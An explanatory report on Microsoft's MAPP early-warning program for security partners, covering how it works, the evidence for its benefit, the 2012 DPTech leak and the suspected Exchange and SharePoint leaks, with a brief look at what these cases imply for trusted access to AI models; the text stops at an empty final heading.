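# Leaks from early vulnerability-warning programs and what they imply for trusted access to AI models

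## How software companies warn partners of flaws before the public

In an early-warning program, also called vendor pre-notification, a software company tells selected partners about security flaws in its products before it publishes the fix. Most of the partners are security firms, which use the notice to prepare defenses for their customers. Microsoft announced one such program, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), in August 2008 and still runs it. These programs depend on secrecy because the details that help a security firm block an attack would also help an attacker mount one.

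### Flaws, patches and the race between them

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended, such as hand over files or run an intruder's commands. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Proof-of-concept code is a small program that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. Defenders use it to test their defenses, and attackers can use it as a starting point for an exploit. A patch is the corrected code that the company sends to its users. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists. An embargo is the agreed period during which those who know of a flaw keep it secret.

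Publishing a patch fixes a flaw but also reveals it. Anyone with both the old and new code can compare them, and the differences point to the mistake. This is a form of reverse-engineering, which means working out how a program functions from the finished product. Microsoft publishes its regular updates on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday, so everyone knows when this work can begin. Prince (2008), in *Microsoft Prepares Patch Tuesday Program for Security Vendors*, quoted Andrew Cushman, then a senior director of security response at Microsoft, as saying that after each release "immediately the hackers and defenders start reverse-engineering those patches". Meanwhile, customers were only beginning to download and evaluate the updates.

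Many customers take months to install patches. The credit-rating firm Moody's analyzed February 2026 data on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. The median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to have exploited and 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). An attacker who needs a week to work out an exploit from a patch can therefore still find many unpatched machines.

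Security products can cover part of that gap. Antivirus software or an intrusion prevention system (a device or program that inspects network traffic and blocks apparent attacks) can use a rule that detects attempts to exploit a particular flaw. The rule protects a computer whose owner has not yet installed the patch. But whoever writes the rule has to understand the flaw, and before 2008, security firms generally learned about Microsoft's flaws from the patch itself, at the same time as attackers.

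### Why Microsoft began the program

Microsoft (2008) explained its reasons for MAPP at Black Hat, a large annual security conference in Las Vegas. Its predictable monthly update schedule had brought an "undesirable cycle" in which exploit code appeared after the updates, sometimes within hours. MAPP would give security firms advance information about the flaws that each month's updates addressed.

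Steve Adegbite, a Microsoft program manager, called the idea a bet. He wrote in *Security through Collaboration* (2008) that defenders who no longer had to reverse-engineer the updates could spend that time improving their protections and delivering them faster. According to Prince, partners would learn what conditions an attack needed and how to recognize the flaw.

The program started work in October 2008, and that same month Microsoft had to patch a Windows flaw, which it labeled MS08-067, outside the monthly schedule. It sent partners the technical details in advance and had its own security engineers meet with them to answer questions. Adegbite (2008) wrote in *MS08-067* that most partners had protections out shortly after the public bulletin, and expected the rest by the end of the day. This is the organizer's own account, written within hours of the event, and it covers how fast the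 protections came out but not how well they worked.

### The cycle from report to feedback

Typically, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to Microsoft, either directly or through an intermediary who passes the report on in confidence. Under what Microsoft (2010) calls "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", the company gets the chance to offer a tested fix before the researcher publishes the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the researcher and the company may go public sooner, with agreed advice for customers. After receiving a report, Microsoft's engineers diagnose the problem, write and test a patch, and schedule it for a Patch Tuesday.

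Before it releases the patch, Microsoft writes guidance for its partners. A small group of them checks this guidance before the others see it. Microsoft introduced this step in *Announcing the 2013 MSRC Progress Report featuring MAPP expansions* (2013) to make the guidance useful to as many firms as possible. It then sends the guidance out hours or days before the patch, depending on the partner's standing. According to Microsoft's current description of the program, the guidance contains technical details, supporting files, and sometimes proof-of-concept code.

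The partners now have until Patch Tuesday to turn the guidance into detection rules, test them and load them into their products. Ideally the rule is ready when the patch appears, so that customers have some protection right away. An older Microsoft program page recommends that customers install the updates as quickly as possible even where a partner's protections are in place, since a rule blocks only the attacks its author foresaw and doesn't fix the flaw.

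Each partner also sends Microsoft two reports after Patch Tuesday. The first, sent after ten days, covers the quality of the guidance. The second, due at 30 days, lists the flaws for which the partner built protections and includes telemetry on them, which is data that the partner's products send back from customers' machines. Partners must submit both to remain in good standing under Microsoft's current rules. The second report also lets Microsoft see whether a partner is using the confidential information it receives each month.

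### Who joins, and what they promise

Membership grew quickly at first. Microsoft (2009) counted 47 partners in July of that year. Microsoft's *MSRC Progress Report Shows Continued Progress of MSRC Key Initiatives* (2011) put the number at 65 a year later and 84 in July 2011. Membership then leveled off, with 81 partners according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished in April 2021. In 2009 the partners ranged from smaller specialists that protected tens of thousands of customers each to mass-market firms that protected hundreds of millions. The current list includes CrowdStrike and Akamai from the United States, Bitdefender from Romania, AhnLab from South Korea, and Alibaba and Baidu from China.

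Adobe, the maker of Reader and Flash, joined in 2010 and used Microsoft's channel to warn the same partners about flaws in its own products. By July 2011 it had supplied guidance on 14 security updates. Adobe's participation also increased the risk from a dishonest partner, who could now sell advance information about flaws in both companies' products.

Microsoft's FAQ sets several conditions for applicants. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell security products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers. They may not make or sell products for attacking networks or applications. This ban includes penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to simulate attacks on their own employer, because the same tools work in real attacks. Applicants must also show that they can protect Microsoft's data until its release, and declare any obligation to report flaws to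 third parties, which matters where a national law requires companies to tell the government.

Partners must also build their protections in-house. A firm that only distributes somebody else's detection rules has no use for the details of a flaw, so admitting it would add a possible source of leaks without protecting anyone new. An earlier version of Microsoft's rules accepted mechanisms that could detect intrusions or defend against them, but the current version excludes products that only detect attacks.

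These conditions give Microsoft grounds to refuse or expel a firm, but they are less useful for detecting a breach. Microsoft can easily notice when a report is missing. A partner that files both reports on time while secretly passing the guidance to a third party would still appear to comply.

### How good is the evidence of benefit?

The most concrete figure for the time MAPP saves comes from Sourcefire, a maker of intrusion-detection products. The company said that before MAPP it took about eight hours to reverse-engineer a patch, write proof-of-concept code and build a detection for the flaw, and that MAPP's guidance cut this to about two hours. Microsoft published the estimate in 2009 as a 75 percent decrease.

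The saving is plausible, because the guidance replaces the steps that used to take the time, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure is a single partner's round-number estimate, given after less than a year of the program and published by the company that runs it, with no explanation of how many flaws it covers or how Sourcefire measured the hours. A year later Microsoft restated the saving as a reduction in risk, reporting that, according to Sourcefire, MAPP had helped reduce "the risk of attack in some cases by more than 75 percent". A cut in analysts' hours does not imply any particular cut in customers' risk of attack.

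Later claims are broader and harder to check. Microsoft's *Community-Based Defense* (2010) described partners as having protections ready when the updates came out and ahead of attackers' exploits. By 2013 the company said the program helped protect more than a billion customers and "significantly reduces" the time partners need, but it gave no figure for the reduction. The customer count measures how many people use the partners' products, and none of these announcements gives the number of attacks that early notice stopped. A useful analysis would compare the attacks that partners' rules blocked in the first days after a patch with those that would have succeeded had the rules arrived some hours later. The 30-day reports presumably contain some of the data needed for this.

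Participants who spoke to Bloomberg in 2021 widely regarded the program as a critical tool for defending against attacks, though they also gain commercially from early access. Ben Hawkes of Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, took the opposite view in the same month, writing after a suspected leak. Security Conversations' *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (2021) quoted him as saying that the program's "net balance" favored attackers at the time, though he offered no measurement either.

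Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner, which limits what any head start over the patch can achieve. By Google's measure, the average time between a patch and the first exploitation was 63 days in 2018. It fell to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reads the negative number as a sign that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists. A few zero-days that attackers used for months would pull the average down sharply. Still, when a flaw is exploited before it is patched, the partners' rules may come after the first victims, and then they help only the customers whom the attackers have not yet reached.

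The case for early warning rests mainly on the reasoning that a defender who starts earlier finishes earlier. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and one firm's timing measurements support it. But nobody has shown publicly how much harm early warning prevents.

### More partners, more days, more exposure

Each additional partner extends protection to its own customers but is also one more organization that could leak the secret. If, for illustration, every partner independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 38 percent with 47 partners and about 57 percent with 84. Coverage does not grow as steadily, because a handful of mass-market firms accounts for most of the customers. The eightieth partner may add a few tens of thousands of people and as much risk as the first. Admitting it may still be justified if it serves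 a country or an industry that the large firms neglect, but that case has to be made for each partner individually.

Adding days of notice increases the expected exposure even faster, because a leak becomes more likely and an early leak gives attackers more time before any patch exists. If a leak is equally likely on each day, moving from one day's notice to five makes a leak about five times as likely and the attackers' average lead five times as long, so the expected exposure rises roughly 25-fold. If a dishonest partner passes everything on as soon as it arrives, only the lead grows, and the exposure rises fivefold. The benefit of the extra days to partners is less clear. By Sourcefire's figures, one detection takes two hours, well within a single day. Security Conversations reported that Katie Moussouris, who had helped explain Microsoft's disclosure policy in 2010, suggested returning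 to the original 24 hours.

In 2013 Microsoft offered selected partners longer notice, three business days, so that they could build better protections. The number of flaws has since become a second reason for longer notice. In 2026 Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security updates on three consecutive Patch Tuesdays, and a firm with hundreds of flaws to study cannot finish overnight if each takes two hours.

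Artificial intelligence has made a head start more valuable and a leak more harmful. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported on a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave an AI model that anyone can download a set of fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers are interested in the same method, and Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, described a framework built for it. Defenders who wait until Patch Tuesday to begin work therefore start late, since attackers can turn the patches into exploits at little cost.

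The same speed makes small leaks dangerous. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, received a private report of a flaw. He gave his own AI agent only a rough idea of where to look, and it produced a working exploit in under a minute. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that probes for the same flaw reached his server within about ten minutes of his posting a fix for review. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who relays Madhavapeddy's point that discovery this fast appears incompatible with how open-source projects now handle embargoes. Partners in early-warning programs receive far more than a rough idea, and even a careless remark from one of their employees may now be enough to produce an exploit.

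AI companies face a similar choice with models that can find and exploit flaws. Giving more organizations access lets them repair more software, but it also creates more places from which access to the model, or its findings, might leak. Poireault reported that Moody's analysts consider restricted access to the most capable models one of the barriers currently limiting large automated attacks, and that they expect this barrier to be temporary.

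## The 2012 Windows leak: a partner identified and removed

The clearest known leak from MAPP happened in March 2012. Proof-of-concept code for a serious Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese-language website within days of the patch, and the researcher who had found the flaw recognized his own work in it. Seven weeks later, Microsoft named one of its partners, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, and removed it from the program. There is strong public evidence that the code originated at Microsoft, but the only public evidence against DPTech in particular is Microsoft's own statement.

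### From a private report to a public file

Luigi Auriemma, an Italian security researcher, found the flaw in May 2011 in Windows' Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets a person operate one computer from another over a network. Microsoft (2012) rated it a critical remote code execution flaw, meaning an outsider could run commands on the machine and take complete control of it. Because an attacker needed no password on many systems, researchers feared a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

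Auriemma sold his discovery to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a Hewlett-Packard program that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the affected companies. He included a packet (a block of data sent over a network) that triggered the flaw. ZDI reported the flaw to Microsoft on August 24, 2011 (Zero Day Initiative, *ZDI-12-044*, 2012). By Auriemma's reconstruction, Microsoft built a small test program around his packet that November.

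Microsoft released the patch, MS12-020, on March 13, 2012. MAPP partners had received their guidance about 24 hours earlier, according to an article from the security news site Threatpost, preserved in the vulnerability database Vulners. In Microsoft's *CVE-2012-0002* (2012), the engineers Suha Can and Jonathan Ness predicted that attackers would have a working exploit within 30 days, but said they would be surprised to see one in the next few days.

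By March 15, code that triggered the flaw was on a Chinese download site. The next day Auriemma announced that the code contained his packet. In a response the same day, Yunsun Wee, a director in Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, wrote that the details of the code "appear to match the vulnerability information shared with" MAPP partners and that Microsoft was investigating. On May 3 Microsoft announced that it had removed DPTech, a maker of firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, from the program for breaching its non-disclosure agreement.

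### Was the code public before the patch?

Some accounts say the code was published before Microsoft released a patch, which would mean anyone could have used it while customers had no fix to install. Burt (2012), in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*, wrote that its publication gave potential hackers what they needed before Microsoft could release a patch. Threatpost's report on the removal, also preserved by Vulners, gives the same order of events. Both articles date from May.

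Reports from the week of the leak date the posting to the day of the patch or soon after. Threatpost's first article said the file was on the Chinese site on the Tuesday of the patch. A reader commenting on Frantzen's *INFOCON Yellow* (2012), a March 16 alert from the SANS Internet Storm Center, said it had appeared two days earlier. Dark Reading's *Microsoft slams Windows exploit code disclosure* placed it two days after the patch. Microsoft's bulletin states that nobody had publicly disclosed the flaw when the company issued the patch, and Wee's statement says Microsoft learned of the code on March 15. These dates are consistent if the file was on the site for a day or so before it drew much attention. It probably became public after the patch, on March 13 or 14.

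The confusion may come from a different claim, reported by Naraine (2012) in *Exploit code published for RDP worm hole; Does Microsoft have a leak?*, that Chinese hackers had MAPP information before the patch came out. His sources were anonymous, though one was a researcher with access to the MAPP material. The claim is plausible, since a partner that leaked the guidance on arrival would have given the recipient up to a day's lead. But holding the code privately for a day is different from publishing it, and Microsoft knew of no attacks using the flaw when it released the patch.

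### Tracing the file to Microsoft

Auriemma had altered his packet by hand to make testing easier, which gave it features that anyone reconstructing the flaw from the patch would have been unlikely to reproduce. He wrote that he first thought the Chinese hackers "were really similar to me", then saw that the leaked code contained his packet unchanged. Attackers were certainly studying the patch at the time, but the identical packet made independent discovery very unlikely.

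The packet alone could not identify the source of the leak, because Auriemma, ZDI and Microsoft had all held it. SC Magazine's *Exploit for gaping Microsoft RDP hole may have gotten help* reported better evidence from the program around the packet, which dated from November 2011 and contained a label combining a number with the initials of the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles reports of flaws. Auriemma told Naraine that he had never given Microsoft an exploitable program. He concluded that Microsoft had written this one for internal tests and that it had probably leaked on its way to partners.

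The November date is also the best evidence in ZDI's favor. ZDI had sent its report to Microsoft in August, more than two months before the program existed. Aaron Portnoy, who managed ZDI's security research, said that ZDI encrypted its reports and had no part in what happened to them afterward. According to another Threatpost article on Vulners, he added that Microsoft had confirmed ZDI was not the source. ZDI had a reputation to protect, so its denials alone would be weak evidence.

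Auriemma denied leaking the code too. He explained in Redmond Magazine's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* (2012) that he kept his work private after the patch because he was curious to see who would produce a proof of concept first. The label and the November date also support his denial, since they suggest that the program was made at Microsoft after he had sold the flaw.

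That left Microsoft and its partners. Threatpost considered a careless partner, a rogue employee at a partner, a Microsoft insider and a break-in at the response center. It thought a break-in unlikely because other exploits would probably have leaked too, and an intruder would be unlikely to reveal the theft by posting identifiable code. A Microsoft insider was harder to rule out. Researchers told Threatpost that the file held information available only to MAPP members, and Wee's statement supported them, but someone at Microsoft could have leaked the same material. Auriemma favored the MAPP explanation but admitted to "some doubts", which only Microsoft's investigation could settle.

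### From the program to one partner

If Microsoft sent the same file to all of MAPP's 80 or so partners, the contents could show that it came from the program but not which partner had leaked it. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* quotes HD Moore, the creator of the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit, as saying it was "somewhat surprising that they found it at all." A watermark in each partner's copy would have made the search much easier. Download records or an admission by someone at DPTech might have done the same. Microsoft has never disclosed which method it used.

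Microsoft also did not explain what DPTech had done. In the passage of the May statement that news outlets quoted, Wee said that the investigation into the disclosure of MAPP data had found a breach of the non-disclosure agreement. A DPTech employee may have posted the file, sold it or passed it to an acquaintance who posted it, or the firm may have handled it carelessly. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* went further and reported that DPTech had leaked the information to the web, though it acknowledged that the motive was unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft partnership gives the boot to Chinese security firm* attributed the link between DPTech and the Remote Desktop leak to "reports", because Microsoft had declined to be specific. The link is hard to doubt, because Microsoft had announced an investigation into that leak in March.

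DPTech's side is missing from the coverage. SecurityWeek could not reach the firm, and DPTech did not immediately answer an email from SC Magazine, according to SC Magazine's *Chinese firewall maker booted from Microsoft sharing program*. Microsoft had the original files and the distribution records, so it was far better placed than any outsider to identify the source. It also had an interest in finding that the leak came from outside the company. But a false accusation against a named partner would have been damaging, and Microsoft took seven weeks before accusing DPTech. Its conclusion is probably right, but it has not published its reasons.

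The missing details limit what other programs can learn from the case. If DPTech's managers meant to pass the guidance to attackers, Microsoft should not have admitted the firm. If one employee took a file that too many colleagues could open, the firm might have been an acceptable partner under tighter rules for handling the guidance.

Whoever posted the code made the investigation possible by putting it on a public site with Microsoft's label still inside. If a partner had sold the same file privately, Auriemma would have had no chance to recognize it. SecurityWeek called the case the first violation of MAPP since the program began, but earlier violations could have gone undetected. DPTech may also have passed on guidance from earlier months, and Microsoft did not say whether it had checked.

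### How much harm the leak did

Microsoft said the leaked code could cause a denial of service, meaning it could crash a machine or make it stop responding. It did not give the attacker control. Researchers who tried it told Threatpost it produced the "blue screen of death", Windows' crash screen, on some systems. Dark Reading's May article called it a working exploit and spoke of "weaponization", which overstates what the code could do. Wee wrote on March 16 that Microsoft knew of no public code that could run an attacker's commands through the flaw. In early May, SC Magazine still knew of none, although the 30 days in Can and Ness's forecast had ended in mid-April. Attackers may have built such an exploit and kept it to themselves.

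The potential harm was much larger. Security researcher Dan Kaminsky scanned part of the internet on March 16 and estimated that as many as five million machines were using Remote Desktop, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft RDP Vulnerability Leak Shines Light on Bug Sharing Program*. That is an upper bound on exposure because some of those machines already had the patch or required a login first. Most workstations were safe because Windows leaves Remote Desktop off by default.

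The leak mainly saved attackers the time needed to work out how to trigger the flaw. Auriemma explained that a patch can reveal where a flaw is, but that working out how to trigger it "is not always so straight-forward". The leaked program already did this. *Update to this Month's Patch Tuesday Post on MS12-020/CVE-2012-0002* (2012), published on Securelist by the antivirus firm Kaspersky, reported that researchers with connections to Metasploit were already improving the code. A bounty for the first person to turn it into a Metasploit module had reached $1,500.

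Auriemma had been holding back his full analysis and his own proof-of-concept code. He published both on March 16 only because the leak had put his packet into circulation and left him little to protect. This release added to the danger from the leak itself. Frantzen expected it to speed up attackers "significantly", and SANS raised its public alert level for 24 hours.

None of these accounts identifies a victim of the leaked code. Attackers were already working from the patch, so the leak probably made crash code available some days earlier and made a more dangerous exploit easier to write. The recorded harm is small partly by luck, because the file Microsoft had shared only crashed machines and seems to have become public after the patch.

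### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft removed DPTech from the program, which ended the firm's access to future guidance but could not recover the guidance it already had. The reports mention no other penalty. Naming the firm may have been more unusual than removing it, since Security Conversations later reported that Microsoft had quietly removed other partners.

Wee also announced that, starting with the May release, Microsoft had "strengthened existing controls and took actions to better protect our information". The company declined to elaborate. It had some reason for secrecy, because a dishonest partner who knew how Microsoft traced leaks could try to avoid detection. But the statement could describe anything from individually marked files to a stricter email policy, and outsiders cannot judge whether the changes worked.

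Maarten Van Horenbeeck, who managed MAPP, described its existing safeguards in a blog post that same week. Microsoft used non-disclosure agreements, reviewed partners' compliance, and sent the data only as far ahead of the patch as partners needed to prepare. DPTech's agreement did not prevent the leak. The short notice was more useful because it gave attackers only about a day before the patch, even if the data leaked as soon as DPTech received it. Microsoft weakened that safeguard a year later by giving selected partners longer notice.

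Some in the industry thought the program was worth keeping. Andrew Storms, director of security operations at the security firm nCircle, told SecurityWeek in March that its value was "well worth the risk", since many large companies were slow to install patches. Kaspersky, a MAPP partner, thought the leak might be only a "ding" in the program's reputation if Microsoft identified the source and handled it properly. Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) and Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* both mentioned the 2012 case when Microsoft again suspected a leak from MAPP in 2025.

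## Suspected leaks: Exchange in 2021 and SharePoint in 2025

After the DPTech case, Microsoft investigated two more suspected leaks from MAPP. Hackers attacked its Exchange email software in early 2021 and its SharePoint document-sharing software in July 2025. Each time, some attacks came after Microsoft had told partners about the flaws but before it released a patch. When Microsoft announced tighter limits on some partners in August 2025, it had not publicly blamed a partner for either attack. A partner may have leaked information in both cases, but most of the public evidence is about timing, which also fits several other explanations.

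### Exchange: two months from report to patch

Exchange Server is email software that organizations run on their own machines. In December 2020 a researcher known as Orange Tsai, at the Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE, found two flaws that together let an outsider take over an Exchange server without a password.

DEVCORE's *ProxyLogon* (2021) is the firm's own account of its dealings with Microsoft. *Operation Exchange Marauder* (2021), by the American security firm Volexity, dates the first known attacks, which Volexity detected on its customers' servers. The Bloomberg report in TechCentral, which relied on four people familiar with Microsoft's investigation, gives the date of the warning to partners. Krebs on Security (2021) and TechTarget's *Timeline of Microsoft Exchange Server attacks raises questions* supply most of the other dates.

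| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 10–31, 2020 | Orange Tsai finds the flaws and combines them into a working exploit | DEVCORE |
| January 3, 2021 | First known attacks | Volexity |
| January 5 | DEVCORE sends Microsoft its report and exploit | DEVCORE |
| January 27 | The Danish security firm Dubex reports an attack on a client to Microsoft | TechTarget |
| February 2 | Volexity warns Microsoft of active attacks | Krebs on Security |
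| About February 18 | Microsoft tells its top tier of MAPP partners | TechCentral |
| February 18 | Microsoft tells DEVCORE that the patch is due on March 9 | DEVCORE |
| February 26–27 | Targeted attacks turn into mass scanning and break-ins | Krebs on Security |
| March 2 | Microsoft releases the patch a week early | Krebs on Security |

The attackers installed backdoors, hidden programs that let them return even after the owner patched the server. Bloomberg reported more than 60,000 compromised systems. Krebs on Security reported hundreds of thousands, and explained that such totals are inexact because they combine partial counts from large internet providers.

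### The first attacks came too early for a partner leak

A leak from MAPP cannot explain the January attacks. Hackers were using the flaws more than six weeks before Microsoft told its top-tier partners, and two days before Microsoft received DEVCORE's report. Volexity first dated the attacks to January 6, then revised this to January 3. Dubex separately saw an attack on January 18.

Matthew Meltzer, an analyst at Volexity, told TechTarget that the early attackers chose their targets carefully and mainly wanted particular people's email. Attacks this narrow are easy to miss, so they may have begun even earlier. On January 29 the security company Trend Micro described break-ins through Exchange but attributed them to a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2020, according to Krebs on Security.

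The Slovak antivirus company ESET thought that either another team had found the flaws independently or someone malicious had obtained the information. The first known attack came only three days after DEVCORE finished its exploit, which makes theft look likely. Risky Business' security newsletter, *Srsly Risky Biz*, noted that state-backed hackers routinely target Taiwan and raised the possibility that someone had been tipped off about Tsai's research. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probes Clue That Hackers Cracked Taiwan Research* (2021) reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the hackers had exploited DEVCORE's findings.

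DEVCORE searched its employees' devices and internal systems in early March and found no break-in, unusual logins or suspicious file access. That is some evidence against theft, but the firm spent only three days checking its own machines, two months later, and could have missed a skilled intruder. Independent discovery would require a coincidence, though a smaller one than the three-day gap suggests, because the attackers may have had their exploit for months before anyone caught them using it.

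### How the exploit spread in late February

In the last days of February, the attacks multiplied and new groups joined in. The security firm Rapid7 detected a marked increase on February 27, and Palo Alto Networks saw attacks the next day. ESET's Matthieu Faou told TechTarget that at first only Hafnium, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group, seemed to have an exploit. He said several other groups then acquired one, for reasons he could not explain.

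Some of these groups attacked before the patch came out on March 2. Faou pointed out in CybersecAsia that they therefore could not have built their exploits by reverse-engineering it. ESET's *Number of APT groups exploiting the latest Exchange vulnerabilities grows* (2021) counted more than ten groups by March 10, but any that started after the patch came out could have reverse-engineered it.

The attackers' code is better evidence than the dates. Palo Alto Networks found that a few of the backdoors used the password "Orange", and Orange Tsai then confirmed that his proof-of-concept code had used the same password. In its record for March 4, DEVCORE also states that the exploit in the attacks was the one it had reported to Microsoft. The attackers probably had DEVCORE's code, although someone might have picked the password by chance or as a joke about a well-known researcher.

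It is harder to tell where they got it. DEVCORE had the code from December 31 and Microsoft had it from January 5. IT World Canada's *Microsoft investigates possible leak that enabled hackers to exploit Exchange* cited a Wall Street Journal report that some tools from the late-February attacks resembled proof-of-concept code that Microsoft had distributed in confidence. That would make Microsoft's partners a third possible source. But the resemblance points to a partner only if Microsoft's version differed from DEVCORE's. The program leaked in 2012 contained a label from Microsoft's response center, but none of the reports on Exchange describes a comparable mark.

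The dates do not identify the source either. Mass scanning began about eight days after Microsoft told its partners, which is enough time for a leak to reach several groups. But Microsoft also gave DEVCORE the patch date on February 18, so anyone reading DEVCORE's or Microsoft's correspondence would have learned it at about the same time as the partners. Bloomberg connected the surge to Microsoft's later message telling DEVCORE that the patch was nearly ready. DEVCORE dates that message to February 27, when the mass scanning had probably already started.

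The hackers may not have needed a tip. Dubex had stopped an attack on its client in January, which could have alerted the hackers that defenders had noticed them. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the hackers either knew that their exploit would soon be worthless "or simply guessed". Either way, they had good reason to use it as widely as possible and little to lose by sharing it with other groups.

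If Hafnium stole DEVCORE's code in December and shared it in February, that would explain the password, the new groups and the January attacks without any leak from MAPP. A partner leak would not explain the January attacks, which would need a separate cause, such as independent discovery. The theft explanation is simpler, but nobody has reported any trace of a theft. Comparing the January attackers' tools with DEVCORE's code would help test it. Bowen Hsu, a senior project manager at DEVCORE, told TechTarget that the firm did not know when attackers had started using the code.

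### Microsoft's inquiry into its partners

Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft's investigation focused on at least two Chinese partners, which they did not name. Four MAPP participants said they had recently given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, in some cases without being asked. Such logs might show a partner sending files to an outsider, but they would be less likely to reveal that an employee had described the flaw over the phone.

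Microsoft said in March 2021 that it had seen no indications of a leak from inside the company and had "not yet drawn any conclusions" about the surge. The following month, it declined to discuss possible partner leaks with Bloomberg. China's foreign ministry responded that the country "resolutely opposes any form of online attacks or infiltration" and urged the media to avoid "groundless speculation".

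Breaking Defense's *How Did Multiple Threat Groups Know About Exchange Patches Before Release* (2021) relayed reports that Microsoft was also looking at DEVCORE, and that DEVCORE was a MAPP member. If so, a MAPP member could have leaked information that it did not get from MAPP. DEVCORE denied sharing anything about the flaws or the planned patches before Microsoft's announcement.

Bloomberg's April 2021 report does not mention Microsoft removing any partner over the suspected Exchange leak. Two of its sources thought Microsoft was unlikely to remove any Chinese partner.

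### SharePoint: two pairs of flaws

Organizations use SharePoint Server to store and share documents. In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a Vietnamese researcher, broke into it at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and won $100,000. Trend Micro organized the contest, according to *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Trend Micro now also runs the Zero Day Initiative, the program that bought Auriemma's discovery before the 2012 leak.

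Khoa's attack, nicknamed ToolShell, combined two flaws. Microsoft patched both on July 8, but attackers could get around the patch. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) lists the original flaws as CVE-2025-49704 and CVE-2025-49706. CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771 cover the ways around the first patch.

Press accounts often merge the two pairs of flaws. Red Hot Cyber (2025), for instance, reported that the contest in May had revealed the later pair, but those flaws bypass a patch that did not yet exist. The difference matters for the suspected leak because Microsoft's notices to partners in June and early July presumably described the flaws it was about to patch, and could hardly have described weaknesses it had not yet noticed in the patch.

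Satter's Reuters article, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, gives the dates of the notices. The Dutch security firm Eye Security scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers, and its *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) dates the mass attacks. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770 Frequently Asked Questions About Zero-Day SharePoint Vulnerability Exploitation* (2025) records when outside researchers reproduced the attack, and Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) covers the later patches.

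| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | Khoa demonstrates the original pair of flaws | Claims Journal |
| June 24, July 3 and July 7 | Microsoft notifies MAPP partners | Satter |
| July 7 | First known attempts to exploit the original pair | Microsoft |
| July 8 | Microsoft releases the first patch | Claims Journal |
| July 14 | The German firm Code White announces that it has reproduced the attack | Tenable |
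| July 17 | A first wave of attacks, probably a test | Eye Security |
| July 18–19 | Two large waves | Eye Security |
| July 19–21 | Microsoft warns customers and releases patches for the later pair | Microsoft |
| August 20 | Microsoft announces limits on some partners | Satter |

### The mass attacks came after the first patch

The Wire China, a business magazine, reported that Chinese hackers "staged a massive global campaign" one day before Microsoft planned to release its fix. If that were true, a leak would be much easier to believe, because many attackers would have had a working exploit before any patch existed.

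The technical evidence contradicts it. Microsoft wrote only that its analysis "suggests" hackers were trying to exploit the original flaws as early as July 7. The Israeli security company Check Point (2025) also found the first signs of exploitation that day. But Eye Security saw no wave of attacks until July 17, and Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025) gives the same date for the earliest exploitation it could confirm. Kaspersky's *ToolShell* dates widespread exploitation to July 18. Reuters reported that security firms noticed the surge about ten days after the patch. Techzine pointed out that the July 7 attempts may have failed.

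It is less clear whether the patch would have stopped the mass attacks. Eye Security first called them zero-day attacks, then corrected itself on July 29, concluding that the attackers had used the original pair of flaws and that servers with the July 8 patch should have been immune. But Sophos had described a new zero-day, and Rapid7 had reported attacks on one of the later flaws.

Kaspersky's tests help reconcile these accounts. The captured attack it analyzed relied on the original flaws, but a trivial change let the attack get past the patch. Some attackers may have made that change. heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* noted that Microsoft had never said the attacks hit only unpatched servers, and called on the company to say whether they had hit any customers who patched promptly. Microsoft's guidance said that the July update had "partially addressed" the flaws under attack.

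Bloomberg's count of victims also needs correcting. Its August article, which Claims Journal also carried, said the attackers had breached more than 400 government agencies and corporations. Eye Security's count of about 400 was of computer systems, and one organization can run several. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally* reports that, as of July 23, the firm had found 396 compromised systems in at least 145 organizations across 41 countries. The true number of organizations is probably higher, because a scan cannot find every break-in. Check Point reported more than 300 organizations by July 24, but that figure includes failed attempts.

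### The case for a SharePoint leak

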